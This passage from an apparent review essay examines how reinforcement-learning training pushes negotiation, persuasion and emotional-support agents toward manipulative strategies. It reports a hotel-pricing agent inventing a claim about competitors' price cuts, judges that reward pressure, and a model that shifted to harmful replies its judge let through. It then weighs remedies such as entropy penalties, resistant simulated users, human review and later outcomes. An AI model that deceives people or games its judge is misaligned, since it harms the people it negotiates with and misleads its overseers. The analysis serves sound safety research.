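Some of the signals also reward pressure. The judge deducts five points if the manager is calm and the agent fails to pursue a lower price. In one pair from the preference data, a manager asks whether 83 RMB would leave any profit. Both answers propose 90 RMB, but only the preferred one begins "Of course there would—please don't joke", which we would call minimisation in emotional support.

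According to its instructions, the agent knows only the target price and the current price and must not fabricate information. In a reply that the paper presents as better than the human-written example, the agent tells a manager that several nearby e-sports hotels have already lowered their prices. The human-written reply makes no such claim. If the agent knew only what its instructions say, it invented the claim. The instructions give claiming to know a neighbouring hotel's exact price as an example of fabrication, but the agent's claim is too vague to match that example.

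REPO made the agent more effective. Three experts rated its conversations 4.63 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.30 for GRPO, another reinforcement learning method. On 45 conversations that an earlier model had handled badly, REPO fixed the problem in 93%, the same share as two simpler training methods. It fixed the problem without introducing a new one in 76% of the 45, compared with 31% to 44% for the other methods.

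Fliggy then compared the agent with its existing system in 9,653 real conversations. Hotels agreed to 25.3% of the agent's price requests, compared with 19.3% of the existing system's. The two systems worked on different principles, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge or the rules. Zeng, Chen and colleagues did not measure manipulation.

When developers notice a new fault, they add a rule or change the judge's instructions and continue training. This is quick, but it only addresses faults that somebody has noticed. The model can then develop other faults, as in Williams and colleagues' filtering experiments, where it shifted to harmful replies that the judge let through.

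### Rewarding variety

Penalties for concentration would address the narrowing itself. A common one in reinforcement learning adds an entropy bonus, so that training maximises

expected reward + τ · entropy

A larger τ makes variety more valuable. The best policy gives each strategy a probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is its expected reward. This resembles the earlier formula for a penalty on distance from the starting policy, but the starting probabilities have disappeared. In the invented example with four strategies, where threats begin at 4% and succeed more often in simulation than with people, the results are:

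| τ | Share of threats | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bonus) | 100% | 30.0% |
| 0.05 | 71% | 35.8% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 40.5% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 44.2% |
| very large | 25% | 45.0% |

The bonus helps, but no value of τ brings threats below a quarter of all choices, because the bonus evens out how often the four strategies are chosen without distinguishing good ones from bad. Sinha and colleagues' correction for popular options has the same limitation.

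A penalty for departing from human choices makes more sense because it doesn't treat all strategies as equally desirable. If threats made up only 0.1% of the human choices the planner had learned from, a penalty weight of β = 0.05 would keep them to 0.7%. But the penalty wouldn't discourage guilt appeals that human persuaders used often, and a larger difference in simulated rewards could still outweigh it.

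With the ordinary lists, more variety could be an improvement. A supporter that asks questions as well as giving advice is likely to understand more, even though it can't learn from the bonus when to ask them. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether either penalty changes how often a planner chooses inappropriate strategies.

### Changing the simulated user

One remedy for training partners that give in too easily is to train them to resist. *Battling against Tough Resister* (Wang, Tian et al., 2025) presents GAIA, in which a persuader and a resister each have a planner and learn by playing against each other. The persuader's planner receives guesses about the resister's emotion, goal and next move. To vary the resisters, the researchers give them different personalities and use versions of the resister's planner saved at different stages of its initial training.

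The two planners play a zero-sum game, so any reward the persuader gains, the resister loses. In negotiation, the reward depends on the price. In a second task, countering hate speech, it depends on how much less hateful the other person's messages become. Training aims for an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither planner could gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy alone. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue mathematically that more varied resisters raise the minimum improvement the persuader can expect, and report better results than earlier methods on three datasets.

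Training the resister should remove some easy wins, because a resister that loses reward for giving in to a bluff should give in less often. But the training changes only how the resister chooses a strategy. The language model that writes its messages may still be too agreeable to refuse when the strategy calls for it.

The zero-sum reward also makes the resister an odd substitute for a real seller, who wants to sell and loses something when talks fail. A zero-sum seller has no such interest, so it could learn to resist polite offers as stubbornly as threats, leaving the planner no reason to prefer polite offers. If threats prove hardest to resist, equilibrium play will include them. In emotional support, an opponent that tries to stay distressed would make little sense.

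*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tries to make simulated users more realistic. Its method, Persona Policies, has a language model repeatedly revise a program that writes the users' instructions. A revision scores well if a classifier mistakes the resulting users for people and if the users cover the range of behaviour in real conversations. The successful programs produced users who withheld their order number at first, answered one question at a time or typed in lowercase. In a blind test, annotators judged these users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulated users.

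In the earlier comparison with 36 participants, the customer-service agent trained partly on the more realistic users completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other agent, and took unwanted actions in 10.2% of conversations, compared with 18.6%. If the 239 conversations were split about evenly between the agents, the difference in completed tasks could easily be due to chance, while the difference in unwanted actions is on the borderline of statistical significance.

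Unwanted actions are the closest thing to a measure of harm to the other person in these experiments, but an agent can change the wrong booking without manipulating anyone. The classifier uses 19 features of how people write and react, such as message length and how often they push back. A simulated seller could match people on all 19 and still accept a threatening offer too often.

Suh and colleagues' simulated user, trained on human messages, also improved results with people, but the task was writing help. Huang and colleagues found that personas did not reduce preference bias, but they did not measure whether personas affected the use of inappropriate strategies. So none of these changes to the simulated user has been shown to make a planner less manipulative. Huang and colleagues could test this directly by training the same planners on the same longer lists with each kind of simulated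 user and comparing how often the planners adopt inappropriate strategies.

### Human review and later outcomes

Human reviewers can catch what automatic checks miss, depending on what they look for. Fliggy's annotators had instructions to write replies that would make a successful negotiation more likely and secure a lower price, and to improve the conversation for the hotel. A reviewer with these aims could easily approve a persuasive falsehood. To reject the line about nearby hotels, the reviewer would also need to know whether those hotels had cut their prices.

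Reviewers also need to read enough conversations to catch rare faults. If a fault affects only 2% of conversations, as when Williams and colleagues' model targeted 2% of users, reviewers need a random sample of 149 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The conversations need to be complete. *LH-DECEPTION* (Xu et al., 2026) describes "chains of deception" in long interactions that tests of single turns can't detect.

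Outcomes measured later could reveal harm that doesn't appear in any transcript. Fliggy's agent argues that lower prices bring more bookings, and the platform has the data to check this. A hotel that sells ten rooms at 140 RMB would need to sell eleven at 128 RMB to earn as much. If the reward depended on the hotel's income over the following week, the agent would no longer gain reward by persuading a manager to make a bad price cut. In the other tasks, the reward could depend on a help-seeker's later distress or on whether a donor asks for a refund. The penalty for changes of mind in charity persuasion is a step in this direction, but it relies on predicted rather than actual outcomes.

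Later outcomes are slow to arrive and depend on more than the conversation. A hotel may fill up because of a festival, so the planner would need many conversations to learn anything from the hotel's income. Some people also won't answer a follow-up survey, and those who felt pressured may be the least likely to answer. None of the planners covered here learned from later outcomes.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort a person's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due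 to age, disability or social or economic situation. A seller who loses $30 on a sofa because of a false final offer has probably not suffered significant harm, but a debt-collection agent that frightens someone into a repayment plan they can't afford is much closer to what the law prohibits.
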